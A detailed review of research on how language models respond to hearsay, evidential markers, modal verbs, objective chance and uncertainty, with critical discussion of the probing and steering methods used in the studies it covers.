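The items come from a dataset based on image captions. Each item has a caption, a statement about the scene, a strengthener sentence that makes the statement more likely, and a weakener sentence that makes it less likely. Jhang used 240 strengthener-weakener pairs, each from a different image. Jhang tested two of the 15 configurations (models with particular settings) on all 240 pairs and the other 13 on 120.

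*Movement* is the change in the estimate, positive if it goes in the expected direction. In an item about two college football players in a game, the weakener is that the players are all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B first gave an estimate of 80%. When the players' age was presented as something "learned", the estimate fell to 0%, a movement of +80 points. When it was presented as something "someone said", the estimate rose to 100%, a movement of −20 points.

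The full measure averages the movements for the strengthener and the weakener:

*s* = ½[(*p*ₛ − *p*₀) + (*p*₀ − *p*ᵥ)] = ½(*p*ₛ − *p*ᵥ).

Here *p*₀ is the estimate before the new information, *p*ₛ the estimate after the strengthener and *p*ᵥ the estimate after the weakener. The starting estimate cancels out. Suppose the strengthener took the football estimate to 90% in both wordings (an invented figure). Then *s* would be ½(90 − 0) = 45 points for the learned version and ½(90 − 100) = −5 points for the reported one.

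With the learned wording, average movement was between 16.1 and 28.9 points in all 15 configurations, so the models did respond to new information. The reported wording reliably reduced it in all of them except gpt-oss-120b, where the reduction of 0.9 points was too small to distinguish from zero, and Qwen3.5-4B, where movement was 0.6 points larger with the report. For seven configurations, Jhang also gives the share of estimates that moved the wrong way:

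| Configuration | Movement, learned (points) | Reduction when reported (points) | Wrong way, learned (%) | Wrong way, reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6 | 17.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 22.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
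| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

The two Gemini rows differ only in how much reasoning the model did before answering, which made no difference to the reduction.

A simple discount would make every movement smaller without changing its direction. For example, someone who gives an anonymous report 80% of the weight of a known fact would move 80% as far. The football item doesn't fit this pattern, and movement in the wrong direction was more common with reports in all seven configurations.

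However, the higher rate of wrong-way movement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models' answers are noisy. When Jhang asked Qwen3-8B the same question twice, the two estimates differed by 9.6 points on average. If a report shrinks a movement to a few points, noise of that size will push some estimates to the wrong side of the starting point. Even with the learned wording, 45% to 77% of wrong-way movements, depending on the configuration, were no larger than 10 points. Noise is a poorer explanation for the wrong-way movements of GPT-6.1 Sol, whose repeated estimates differed by only 2.3 points.

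The separate results for strengtheners and weakeners give a better reason to doubt a simple discount, which would have reduced the responses to both by the same proportion. With reports, OLMo-2's average response to strengtheners fell from 14.4 to 4.7 points, while its response to weakeners stayed at about 26. GPT-6.1 Sol's response fell less for strengtheners (25.9 to 23.3) than for weakeners (24.7 to 16.5). Jhang made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

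Jhang suggests two explanations. People often say "someone said" when they don't want to vouch for a claim, and models may have picked up this implication from text. Alternatively, the hearsay wording may lead the model to reason about why somebody would say such a thing instead of whether it is true. The other wording, "something else you learned", presents the information as true, so the experiment compares an endorsed claim with hearsay. A bare statement might fall somewhere in between.

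Some of the dismissals are also sensible. College football players aren't ten years old, so a listener has good reason to ignore an unnamed person who says one is. In another item, a child with a backpack is "running away from home". Five models gave the statement 0% to 5% when they had learned that the child was running away and 60% to 85% when someone had said so. Nobody can say which of these responses is closer to normal human judgment without people's answers to the same questions.

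When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, ten of the 15 configurations gave a wider spread after a report than after the learned version, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The differences are small, and Jhang hadn't planned the comparison. Four configurations, including both Qwen3-8B ones, gave a narrower spread after a report, so the spread is not a general measure of doubt about a source.

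### Reports that contradict what a model knows

Jhang cites a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that adding a hearsay phrase such as "I've heard it's" or an expression of certainty such as "I'm sure" to a question changed how accurately models answered it.

Du and colleagues tested a much wider range of wordings. They created a false version of each of 3,462 facts and expressed it in 19 ways, making 65,778 statements. After a statement such as "I've heard that London is the capital of France", the model had to say whether Paris is the capital and, separately, whether London is. They counted the false claim as accepted only if the model answered No for Paris and Yes for London. They excluded facts that a model got wrong without the misleading statement. They also excluded two models that got too few of the facts right, which left 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

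They then ranked the 19 wordings for each model by how often it accepted the claim, and checked which wordings ranked higher or lower on average than a random ordering would put them. The four most relevant results were:

| Wording | Example | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London | Higher |
| Hearsay | I've heard that London is the capital of France | No significant difference |
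| Belief report | My brother believes the capital of France is London | Lower |
| Weak stance | The capital of France might be London | Lower |

Three of these wordings attribute the claim to another source, and each produces a different result. So if a probe is trained on sentences that cite the World Factbook and sentences that cite somebody's brother, all labelled "hearsay", it could be averaging over differences that affect how models answer.

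The result for "I've heard that" doesn't show that hearsay is as persuasive as a plain statement, because the test compares each wording with the whole set, which includes sarcasm, poetry and baby talk. Accepting a claim in this test also doesn't require believing it. "Suppose London is the capital of France" ranked significantly high, but someone asked to suppose this can reasonably answer the next question with "Yes, London".

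Other work suggests that models respond to who is speaking, although not always sensibly. According to Jhang's review, Schuster and colleagues (2026) found that when two documents conflict, models prefer institutions to individuals and social media, but this preference reverses when the less credible source repeats its claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026) found that models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

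### Trust and the Turkish past tense

Turkish speakers have to choose between two past-tense endings. Grammars traditionally link *-DI* to events the speaker witnessed and *-mIş* to events she inferred or heard about. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) tests whether the choice also depends on how trustworthy the source is.

Seventy-five native speakers completed sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". They used *-DI* in 48.5% of completions with a trusted source and 36.5% with a less trusted one. They used *-mIş* in 23.1% and 33.9%, and neither ending in the rest. With sentences matched for content, the odds of *-DI* over *-mIş* were about twice as high for trusted sources. A rule based only on how the speaker got the information would predict no difference,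 because both kinds of sentence pass on a report.

This result fits theories that connect evidentials with the speaker's commitment as well as her source. It also means that *-mIş* is an imperfect label for hearsay. A corpus search for *-mIş* would find more reports from neighbours than from town councils, and would miss many reports from trusted sources, for which speakers used *-DI*.

Karakaş and Şimşek gave ten language models 200 sentences of this kind in three formats: filling the gap freely, filling it with a past-tense verb, and choosing between the two endings. The table shows how much more often five of the models used *-DI* for trusted sources, as a share of answers with either ending. The comparable figure for people, who filled the gap freely, is +15.9 points.

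| Model | Free gap | Past tense required | Choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +9.6 | +13.4 | +12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Turkish version | +6.9 | +2.2 | +16.0 |
| Orbita | −14.0 | +18.1 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.7 | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Turkish astrology version | −20.4 | −9.7 | +10.9 |

Gemma-3-27B is the only model with a statistically significant shift in the human direction in two formats. In the third format, no shift remained significant after correction for the number of models. Orbita shifted significantly in the first format, but in the opposite direction to humans. The significance tests for that format were run with three answers to the same sentence as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

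In the third format, eight models shifted in the human direction and none shifted the other way. This suggests weak sensitivity to trust, but the eight results aren't independent because the models were all tested on the same sentences. A strong preference for one ending was a bigger obstacle. For example, Novus-7B chose *-DI* for 99% of trusted sources and 98% of less trusted ones, which leaves little room for trust to make a difference. In the free format, only Gemma-3-27B used either ending in at least half its outputs, and one model never used either.

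The models were also small by current standards, and several were Turkish adaptations of older ones. The results show that such models don't reliably match Turkish speakers, but provide little evidence about the strongest systems.

### Asking a model to roll a die

Objective chance is easier to test than hearsay because the right probabilities are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten instructions such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die". They ran each instruction five times unchanged and five times with an added phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The prompts imply the odds without stating them as numbers.

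Both services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so a researcher can see how a model divides its probability among the faces of a die without asking for thousands of rolls. The table gives the average probability of the model's chosen answer for the versions with the added phrase.

| Instruction | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
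| Roll a fair die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Spin a roulette wheel | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

Every answer was a possible outcome, but both models always flipped heads and always rolled a four. Toney-Wails and Wails also measured entropy, the spread of a distribution in bits:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and a die that always lands on four has an entropy of 0. The entropy of GPT-4.1's output was 0.28 bits for "a six-sided die" and 0.45 for "a fair six-sided die", so adding *fair* brought it only slightly closer to a fair die. For DeepSeek, adding *fair* raised the average probability of a four from 0.3 to 0.593, which is further from one in six.

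The DeepSeek figures are a little suspicious. If a four had a probability of 0.3, five fours in five rolls would happen only about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ = 0.0024). Perhaps the service didn't draw its answers from the reported probabilities. Some of the ten instructions are also poor tests of chance. "Pick a Shakespeare play" isn't a request for a random choice unless it includes "uniformly at random", so always picking *Hamlet* isn't a mistake.

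Earlier researchers found similar behaviour even when they stated the odds. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) used sentences in which somebody draws a marble from a bag of, for example, 98 blue and 99 red ones. The next word should be *red* with a probability of 99/197, or 50.2%. GPT-4o gave it 99.7%, although the researchers had asked the chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers. Word order also mattered. GPT-4o-mini often chose the colour mentioned first, and Llama-3.1-8B the second. Lovering and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Van Koevering and Kleinberg, who found that models' coin flips favoured heads and whichever outcome came first in the prompt.

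All of these models are now old, but the results still matter to anyone who wants to study objective chance with token probabilities, because they raise the question of what those probabilities measure.

### What a sharp distribution means

Toney-Wails and Wails found that their models' answers did not match the odds, even though GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek described the odds correctly when discussing the scenarios. Similarly, a person who says "four" every time she is asked to roll an imaginary die might still know that each face has a one in six chance.

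A token probability is the probability that the model will write a certain word next, which may differ from the probability the model would assign to the event. The difference is clearest when the question asks for a probability. Asked "What is the probability that a fair die lands on four?", a model that understands dice should put nearly all its token probability on "one in six".

Always naming the same face also costs nothing in accuracy. Suppose that a model guesses face *i* with probability *q*ᵢ and somebody then throws a fair die. The chance that the guess is right is

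Σ *q*ᵢ × 1/6 = 1/6,

because the *q*ᵢ add up to 1. A model that always says "four" does exactly as well as one that spreads its guesses evenly.

When the odds are unequal, a sharp distribution produces more correct guesses than one that matches the odds. If a bag holds 17 red and 99 blue marbles, always guessing blue is right 99/116 = 85% of the time. A model that matches the odds, guessing blue 85% of the time and red 15%, is right only 0.853² + 0.147² = 75% of the time. Training that rewards correct guesses would therefore push a model away from matching the odds, even if the model represented them accurately.

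Training on ordinary text, by contrast, rewards a model for giving more probability to the word that actually comes next, so over many texts the model scores best by matching how often each word follows. If the colours in those texts came from fair draws, a well-trained model would match the odds. The standard used by Lovering and colleagues is therefore more natural for *base models*, which have had only this first stage of training, than for chat models, which were then trained to follow instructions.

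Base models are harder to test in this way because they put much of their probability on continuations other than the listed answers. In the marble sentences, the base models in the study put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the listed colours, while the chat models put 54% to 100% on them. Further training therefore shifts probability onto the allowed answers, but Lovering and colleagues report that instruction training also makes the distributions too sharp, with probability concentrated on too few answers.

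The sharpness is a fault when someone uses a model to produce random outcomes. A simulation of a thousand coin flips is useless if they all land heads. But this is a failure to sample from a distribution, which is a different skill from knowing the distribution. A person can know the odds of a coin and still be bad at writing down a random-looking series of heads and tails.

A flat distribution wouldn't prove understanding either. A model might give each face of a die a probability of one sixth because the six numbers are about equally common in similar texts. It might also give the same probabilities before the throw and after the die has landed out of sight under a cup, so the token probabilities wouldn't distinguish chance from doubt.

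A question that combines a die with a report could separate the two, and would also provide the standard that Jhang's items lack. Suppose that a witness names the right face nine times in ten and otherwise picks a wrong face at random. If she looks under the cup and says that the die landed on four, the probability of a four should rise from 1/6 to

(1/6 × 0.9) / (1/6 × 0.9 + 5/6 × 0.02) = 0.9.

The 0.02 is the chance that she says "four" when the die shows some other face, since she is wrong one time in ten and her errors are split evenly among five faces. If she says, before anyone throws the die, that it *will* land on four, the probability should stay at 1/6, because she has no result to look at. A model that only discounts the words "someone said" would change its estimate by the same amount in both cases.

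## Reading modal meaning and factuality from activations

A model that answers *may* both for a die not yet rolled and for a rolled die hidden under a cup could still have different activations for the two. So far, researchers have mostly searched activations for related distinctions: permission versus knowledge, events that happened versus events that didn't, and ordinary versus impossible events.

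### Early work on BERT

Much of this work began with BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT processes a whole sentence at once and learns by filling in hidden words. In *Probing BERT’s ability to encode sentence modality and modal verb sense*, Wagner and Zarrieß (2023) trained probes on BERT's vectors for modal verbs and for whole sentences. They also trained separate probes for each modal verb and tested whether BERT could fill in a hidden modal. They found that performance differed between varieties of English.

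Jiang and de Marneffe used BERT to predict factuality on their scale from −3 to 3. They combined the final-layer activations of the words naming an event into one vector, which a small network converted into a score. Training also changed BERT's weights, whereas a probe leaves them unchanged. Accurate predictions therefore show that BERT can learn the task, but not that it represented factuality before this training.

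When each dataset had its own output network, the predicted and human scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.90 on six of the seven sets. The correlation was 0.49 on the seventh, MEANTIME, a small news corpus in which most events are factual. When Jiang and de Marneffe trained a model on four of the sets and tested it on two others, MegaVeridicality and CommitmentBank, the correlations were only 0.60 and 0.59, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 when the training data included those sets.

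The errors suggest that BERT had learned what a verb usually implies. In one sentence, a speaker was convinced that some people would turn up at a house in Soho, "but it appears I was mistaken". People gave the arrival a score of −2. The model predicted 0.98, about the same as for other sentences with *convinced*, because its prediction did not reflect the correction at the end. In another, somebody asks "are you saying you don't think anything should be done in the short term". People gave this a neutral 0 because it is only a question, but the model predicted −1.73, as if the speaker had denied that anything should be done.

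Hearsay caused a different problem. On FactBank, 44% of the errors were reported events that the trained annotators had labelled neutral and the model scored as factual. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute this to the other training sets, in which crowd workers had often rated such events as factual. A probe trained on the same mixture would also learn the crowd workers' reading, so its errors on reported events would be weak evidence about whether the underlying model distinguishes a report from a plain statement.

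### Averaging the vectors of *may* and *must*

Başar and colleagues tested whether models that nobody had trained for the task separate the epistemic and root senses of *may* and *must*. For each modal, they

1. ran a model on sentences whose sense was known, and added up the modal's activations from the last four layers;
2. averaged the resulting vectors for each sense, using four fifths of the sentences;
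3. took a sentence from the remaining fifth and computed the cosine between its vector and each average;
4. assigned the sense with the higher cosine.

They repeated this until each fifth of the data had been the test set once. The cosine of two vectors *a* and *b* is *a* · *b* / (|*a*||*b*|), where |*a*| is the length of *a*. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

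Başar and colleagues present this as an alternative to a trained probe, partly because a probe shows only what information somebody can extract, not what the model uses. But their method has the same limitation. If *E* is the epistemic average and *R* the root average, a new vector *h* gets the epistemic label when

*h* · (*E*/|*E*| − *R*/|*R*|) > 0.

The length of *h* appears in both cosines, so it cancels. The rule is therefore a difference-in-means probe, except that it first scales both averages to length 1 and always sets the cutoff at zero. It has fewer parameters to fit than a trained probe, but it still only reads the activations.

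Their other measure, surprisal, is closer to what a model does. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a word in context, so an expected word has low surprisal. When two contexts lead to the same sentence, one can check which context gives *may* lower surprisal.

Three of the seven models were trained on large amounts of general text: RoBERTa (a later version of BERT), GPT-2, and Pythia (6.9 billion parameters). The other four are tiny versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Two were trained on about five million words of speech to children from the CHILDES collection, and two on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

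The four datasets were EPOS, the human-validated stories by Tulling and colleagues, and two versions of the recordings of mothers and two-year-olds, one with the modal sentence alone and one that also includes up to five earlier adult utterances. The table compares the stories, which provide context, with *must* in EPOS, which provides none. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Stories, *may* | Stories, *must* | EPOS, root *must* | EPOS, epistemic *must* |
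|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Pythia | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Small GPT-2, CHILDES | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Small GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Small RoBERTa, CHILDES | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Small RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The three larger models separated the senses almost perfectly when given context. On the recordings, including the earlier utterances also raised accuracy on epistemic *must*, from 0.26 to 0.75 for GPT-2 and from 0.58 to 0.77 for Pythia, although GPT-2's accuracy on root *must* fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

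### Why two models fail on EPOS

Without context, GPT-2 and Pythia assign nearly every *must* to the root sense. Başar and colleagues argue that when nothing indicates which sense is meant, the models default to the more common one. In general American English, *may* is mostly epistemic, while 84% of uses of *must* are root, and both models do well on those senses in EPOS. The surprisal results fit this explanation, since the larger models assigned lower surprisal to *may* in epistemic contexts and to *must* in root ones.

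Word order also contributes. GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right, so in "there must be a lower back injury as well" their vector for *must* depends only on "there must". Even a person couldn't identify the sense from those two words. RoBERTa's vector also reflects the *be* that follows, a useful clue because epistemic *must* often occurs with verbs that describe states.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the table. The small GPT-2 models also work from left to right, yet they get about three quarters of the examples of each sense right, so the words before *must* evidently carry much of the information. On the recordings without context, GPT-2 recognised epistemic *may* only 27% of the time, although that sense is the more common one in general English. Başar and colleagues note this exception and that the set has only 16 examples of each sense of *may*.

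Averaging may be part of the cause. Suppose that nine epistemic examples have the vector (2, 1), a tenth has the much longer vector (0, 90), and the root average is (1, 2). The epistemic average is then (1.8, 9.9), which points almost the same way as the unusual example. A typical epistemic vector has a cosine of 0.60 with the epistemic average and 0.80 with the root average, so the method misclassifies it. The method classifies only the unusual example correctly, which gives an accuracy of 10% on epistemic *must*. Accuracy is 100% on a typical root vector such as (1, 2), even though a straight line could separate the two typical vectors.

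Left-to-right models often give the first token of a text a much longer vector than the rest, and a film subtitle can begin with the modal, as in "Must be the wind." This may have happened in EPOS, but that is a guess. It would be easy to check by scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging, or by leaving out lines that start with *must*. Until that is checked, the 0.08 and 0.19 are poor evidence that GPT-2 and Pythia confuse the two senses.

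### Which words carry the sense

The high scores on the stories have their own problem, because the verb before the shared final clause differs between root and epistemic items. In one root item, Snow White currently lives in the castle, and "the princess assures that the dwarfs may too". In the matching epistemic item, trolls turn into stone in direct sunlight, and "the wizard worries that the dwarfs may too". With *must*, the verb changes from *declares* to *figures*.

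The vector for *may* can include information about that verb, because the model has already processed it. A classifier would probably score well here if it only distinguished verbs of worrying and thinking from verbs of announcing, even if it represented nothing about the modal.

Başar and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the stories. One version leaves out the opening sentence about the castle or the trolls. The other leaves out the princess or wizard and the accompanying verb, so the item ends "The dwarfs may too."

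| Model and modal | Full story | Without the opening sentence | Without the introducing verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, *may* | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2, *must* | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Pythia, *may* | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, *must* | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa, *may* | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa, *must* | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

For GPT-2 and Pythia, the verb matters more than the opening sentence. Surprisal results support this, since the larger models' preference for one sense nearly disappears when the verb is removed. Accuracy without the verb is still 0.78 to 0.89, well above guessing, so the verb isn't the only cue.

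The remaining accuracy could come from a representation of the sense or from other words. The opening sentence differs between the two senses, and if permission stories often start with "as of now", a vector that reflects those words would help to classify them. Training a classifier on only the words of the opening sentences would show how well they predict the sense. No human checked the shortened stories, and some of the lost accuracy may reflect real ambiguity. For example, "Snow White lives in the castle. The dwarfs may too" could mean that the dwarfs are allowed to live there or that they possibly do.

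Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model distinguishes doubt from chance, because the epistemic average for *may* includes every example that annotators didn't label as root. In one EPOS example, a certain wording "may sound a little far-fetched", which is a prediction about listeners, while the wizard's worry is about what sunlight does to dwarfs. If a die sentence were in such a set, its vector would go into the same average as the parcel sentence's.

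### Ordinary, unlikely and impossible events

Other researchers have looked for the plausibility of an event itself, in sentences without *may* or *might*. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories: chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible, and using yesterday is inconceivable, meaning that it makes no sense.

They ran each model on two sentences that differ only in such a word, took the activations at the final full stop, and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences over many pairs to get a direction, which equals the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of sentences. They made a separate direction for each of the six pairs of categories, choosing the layer that worked best on held-out sentences.

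To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along the direction. This is easier than classifying a single sentence, because it needs no cutoff and the two sentences often share much of their wording.

The test pairs came from three other datasets, which had different kinds of impossibility and nonsense. The sentences used to build the directions broke physical laws or put an abstract noun where an object belongs. The new ones included biological impossibilities, such as somebody about to be born with two wings, and objects acting like people. Some were deliberately difficult:

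- "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so a classifier that ignores word order can't separate them.
- Research funded by a *microscope* makes no sense, while research funded by a *traveler* is merely unlikely, although *microscope* fits the topic better.

In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probability on every comparison the new datasets allowed. Sentence probability was misleading for pairs like the microscope and the traveler, but the directions worked on both kinds of difficult pair. This is better evidence than a high score on sentences where one word reveals the label. Results were mixed in smaller models, where sentence probability distinguished probable events from nonsense better than the directions did.

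Lepori and colleagues also found that the distinctions emerged in a consistent order when they compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, and earlier with later training stages of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. Nonsense separated from everything else first, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

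### The fit to human judgements

People don't always agree on what is possible, so Lepori and colleagues also tried to predict how opinions divide. They measured how far each sentence lay along three of the directions and used these measurements in a regression. To predict the answers for one sentence, they fitted the regression to the answers for all the others. The table gives examples for Gemma-2-9B, comparing the share of people who called an event possible with the predictions from the directions and from sentence probability.

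| Someone is about to ... | People | From the directions | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes cleaning a car from cleaning a cloud. The directions distinguish the two and place going five days without sleep between them, an example on which people were almost evenly split. These are selected examples, but the directions also predicted human answers better than sentence probability did across all three datasets that include them. The regression chose its weights to fit people's answers, so this result shows only that the information is available in the activations. The model may not combine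 it in the same way when it writes.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what a model writes by adding them to the activations of two small models as they generated text. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as *spoon*. With the impossible direction added, its continuations included *song*, *video game* and *snake*. The continuations also became steadily more surprising as the added direction changed from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. Lepori and colleagues rightly call the evidence preliminary, because they compared these results only with no intervention, and adding a random vector of the same length might also make a model's writing stranger.

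The direction from probable to improbable concerns how usual an event is rather than its objective chance, although it correlated well with people's ratings of how likely an event is. For example, a die landing on six is perfectly usual but has only a one in six chance. In a sentence such as "Someone chilled a drink using snow", the speaker also states the event as a fact, so any uncertainty is the reader's.

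Plausibility is therefore a third property, besides the marker and the situation, that a supposed uncertainty probe could detect. If all the doubt sentences in a set are about parcels in halls and all the chance sentences are about winning the lottery, a probe could separate them by how ordinary the events are. "The parcel might be in the hall" and "The parcel might be in the volcano" both express doubt, but their activations would probably lie far apart along the plausibility direction.

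### Distance between certain and uncertain sentences

*Mapping Clinical Doubt* doesn't look for a direction. Sridhar and colleagues instead measured how far apart the activations of a certain and an uncertain version are at each layer. Their measure, Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty (MSU), is

MSU(ℓ) = (1/*N*) Σ |*h*ᵢ(certain) − *h*ᵢ(uncertain)|.

Here *h*ᵢ is the activation of the last token of item *i* at layer ℓ, *N* is the number of pairs, and the bars mean the length of the difference. The sentences came from a corpus of persuasive claims about public policy, although the title suggests medical notes.

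In Llama-3.2-1B, the measure rose from 2.67 in the first layer to 31.96 in the last. It also rose steadily in two small Qwen models. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the later layers progressively encode uncertainty.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because activations usually get longer from layer to layer. If every activation became twelve times as long while the angles between them stayed the same, every distance would also grow twelvefold, which is almost exactly the rise in Llama. Dividing each distance by the typical length of an activation at that layer would remove this effect. The same problem affects comparisons between models. Qwen1.5 had the highest average, 16.97 against 9.36 for Llama, but that doesn't show it is the most sensitive to uncertainty unless the models' activations are similar in length.

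The measure also counts every difference between the versions, including the different answer letters, A and B. A control set with the same format but an irrelevant choice, such as *large* against *big*, would give the distance that the letters alone produce, and only the distance beyond that could be due to certainty.

Sridhar and colleagues also used principal component analysis to plot the activations along their two main axes of variation, and found that the certain and uncertain clusters swap sides in some later layers. They interpret this as a reorganisation of meaning, but the clusters can swap sides in the plot when nothing has changed in the model, because the method finds the axes separately for each layer and which end of an axis counts as positive is arbitrary.

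### A signal for "neither true nor false"

A direction from false to true has no obvious place for a statement that the model can't judge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore trained a probe with three classes. They define a statement as true for a model if its probability, given the model's knowledge, reaches a threshold above one half. The statement is false if its negation reaches the threshold, and neither true nor false if both fall short.

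The definition depends only on probability, so it treats doubt and chance alike. The probability of heads is one half both for a coin about to be tossed and for one that has landed under somebody's hand, so "The coin lands heads" counts as neither true nor false in either case. More strangely, with a threshold of 0.8, "The die will land six" counts as false before anyone throws the die, because the probability of another face is 5/6, or about 0.83.

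Most truth probes use the last token of a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead select the useful tokens during training. They score every token in a statement, keep the high-scoring ones from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and fit a linear boundary to those tokens. They trained one probe for true, one for false and one for neither, and combined the three scores into probabilities. A further step withholds the answer when a statement is too unlike the examples used to calibrate the probe.

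They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They report that the models' activations do not always represent truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that they contain a third signal distinct from both. They also report that some models may need a nonlinear probe, in which case no single direction would capture the distinction.

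The third signal is not yet a signal for uncertainty in a text, because the statements in the neither class are worded as confidently as the true ones, with no *might* or *reportedly*. They are about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A program made up the names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones, so no model could have learned whether the statements are true.

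They also share unfamiliar names, and a probe could just be detecting those. A statement such as "Staakess is either in Marbate or not in Marbate" would help separate the two explanations, because it contains the invented names but is true whatever they refer to. If the probe still classified it as neither, the names would be the more likely cause.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also changed the activations to see whether the models use the directions. They added a direction to the activations for an unfinished statement, or subtracted it, and recorded whether the two changes moved the probability of the correct ending in opposite ways. An intervention passed if this happened in more than half of the statements, counting only those where the effect had the most common sign in the set. This test is easy to pass, because small opposite changes to the activations tend to have opposite effects whatever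 the direction means, and the most common sign covers at least half of the statements by definition. A success rate near 100% would be good evidence, but a rate slightly above 50% would not.

Readers may also misread this work's terms when comparing it with other studies. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use *aleatoric* for a model's lack of knowledge about a statement, while most engineers use the word for chance. They use *epistemic* for a probe with too little training.

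Testing the probe on a better-known city would show whether the third signal has anything to do with speaker doubt. All of these models have presumably learned that Riga is in Latvia, whereas the speaker of "Riga might be in Latvia" is unsure. If the probe classified this sentence as neither, it would be responding to the wording. If it classified the sentence as true, it would be tracking what the model has learned about the core proposition rather than the speaker's doubt.

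## Directions that track a model's own uncertainty

Researchers find the best-known "uncertainty directions" from a model's answers to questions, not from sentences such as "Riga might be in Latvia". They record either how the model phrases each answer or whether the answer is right. Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about how many directions there are. Ji and colleagues report a single direction for how hedged the answers are, while Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, report many nearly unrelated directions.

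### One direction for hedged answers

Ji and colleagues asked three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters trivia questions and told them to hedge when they were uncertain. A larger model then scored each answer for decisiveness. In the scoring examples it was given, an answer with "I think" gets 0.8, one with both "I'm not really sure" and "may be" gets 0.6, and one that begins "I don't know" gets 0. A question's hedging score is 1 minus the average decisiveness of several answers.

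From the questions with the highest and the lowest scores, they computed a difference in means and scaled it to length 1. They then *steered* the models, which means that they added the direction *r* to the activations during generation:

*h* ← *h* + α*r*.

All three models hedged more when α was positive and less when it was negative. A direction from one trivia set also worked on the other two.

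One question was which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East. Without steering, the model correctly answered the Harlem River. With α at 0.14, it expressed uncertainty first but still named the river. With α at 1.4, it wrote only that it could not verify the name.

That last answer suggests that the direction mixes hedging with refusal. For their experiments on reducing false answers, Ji and colleagues required a hedging score of at least 0.9 for the "uncertain" class. In the example scores, a heavily hedged guess gets only 0.4 and a refusal gets 1, so this class must be mostly questions the model declined to answer. "The parcel might be in the hall" is much more like a hedged guess than a refusal.

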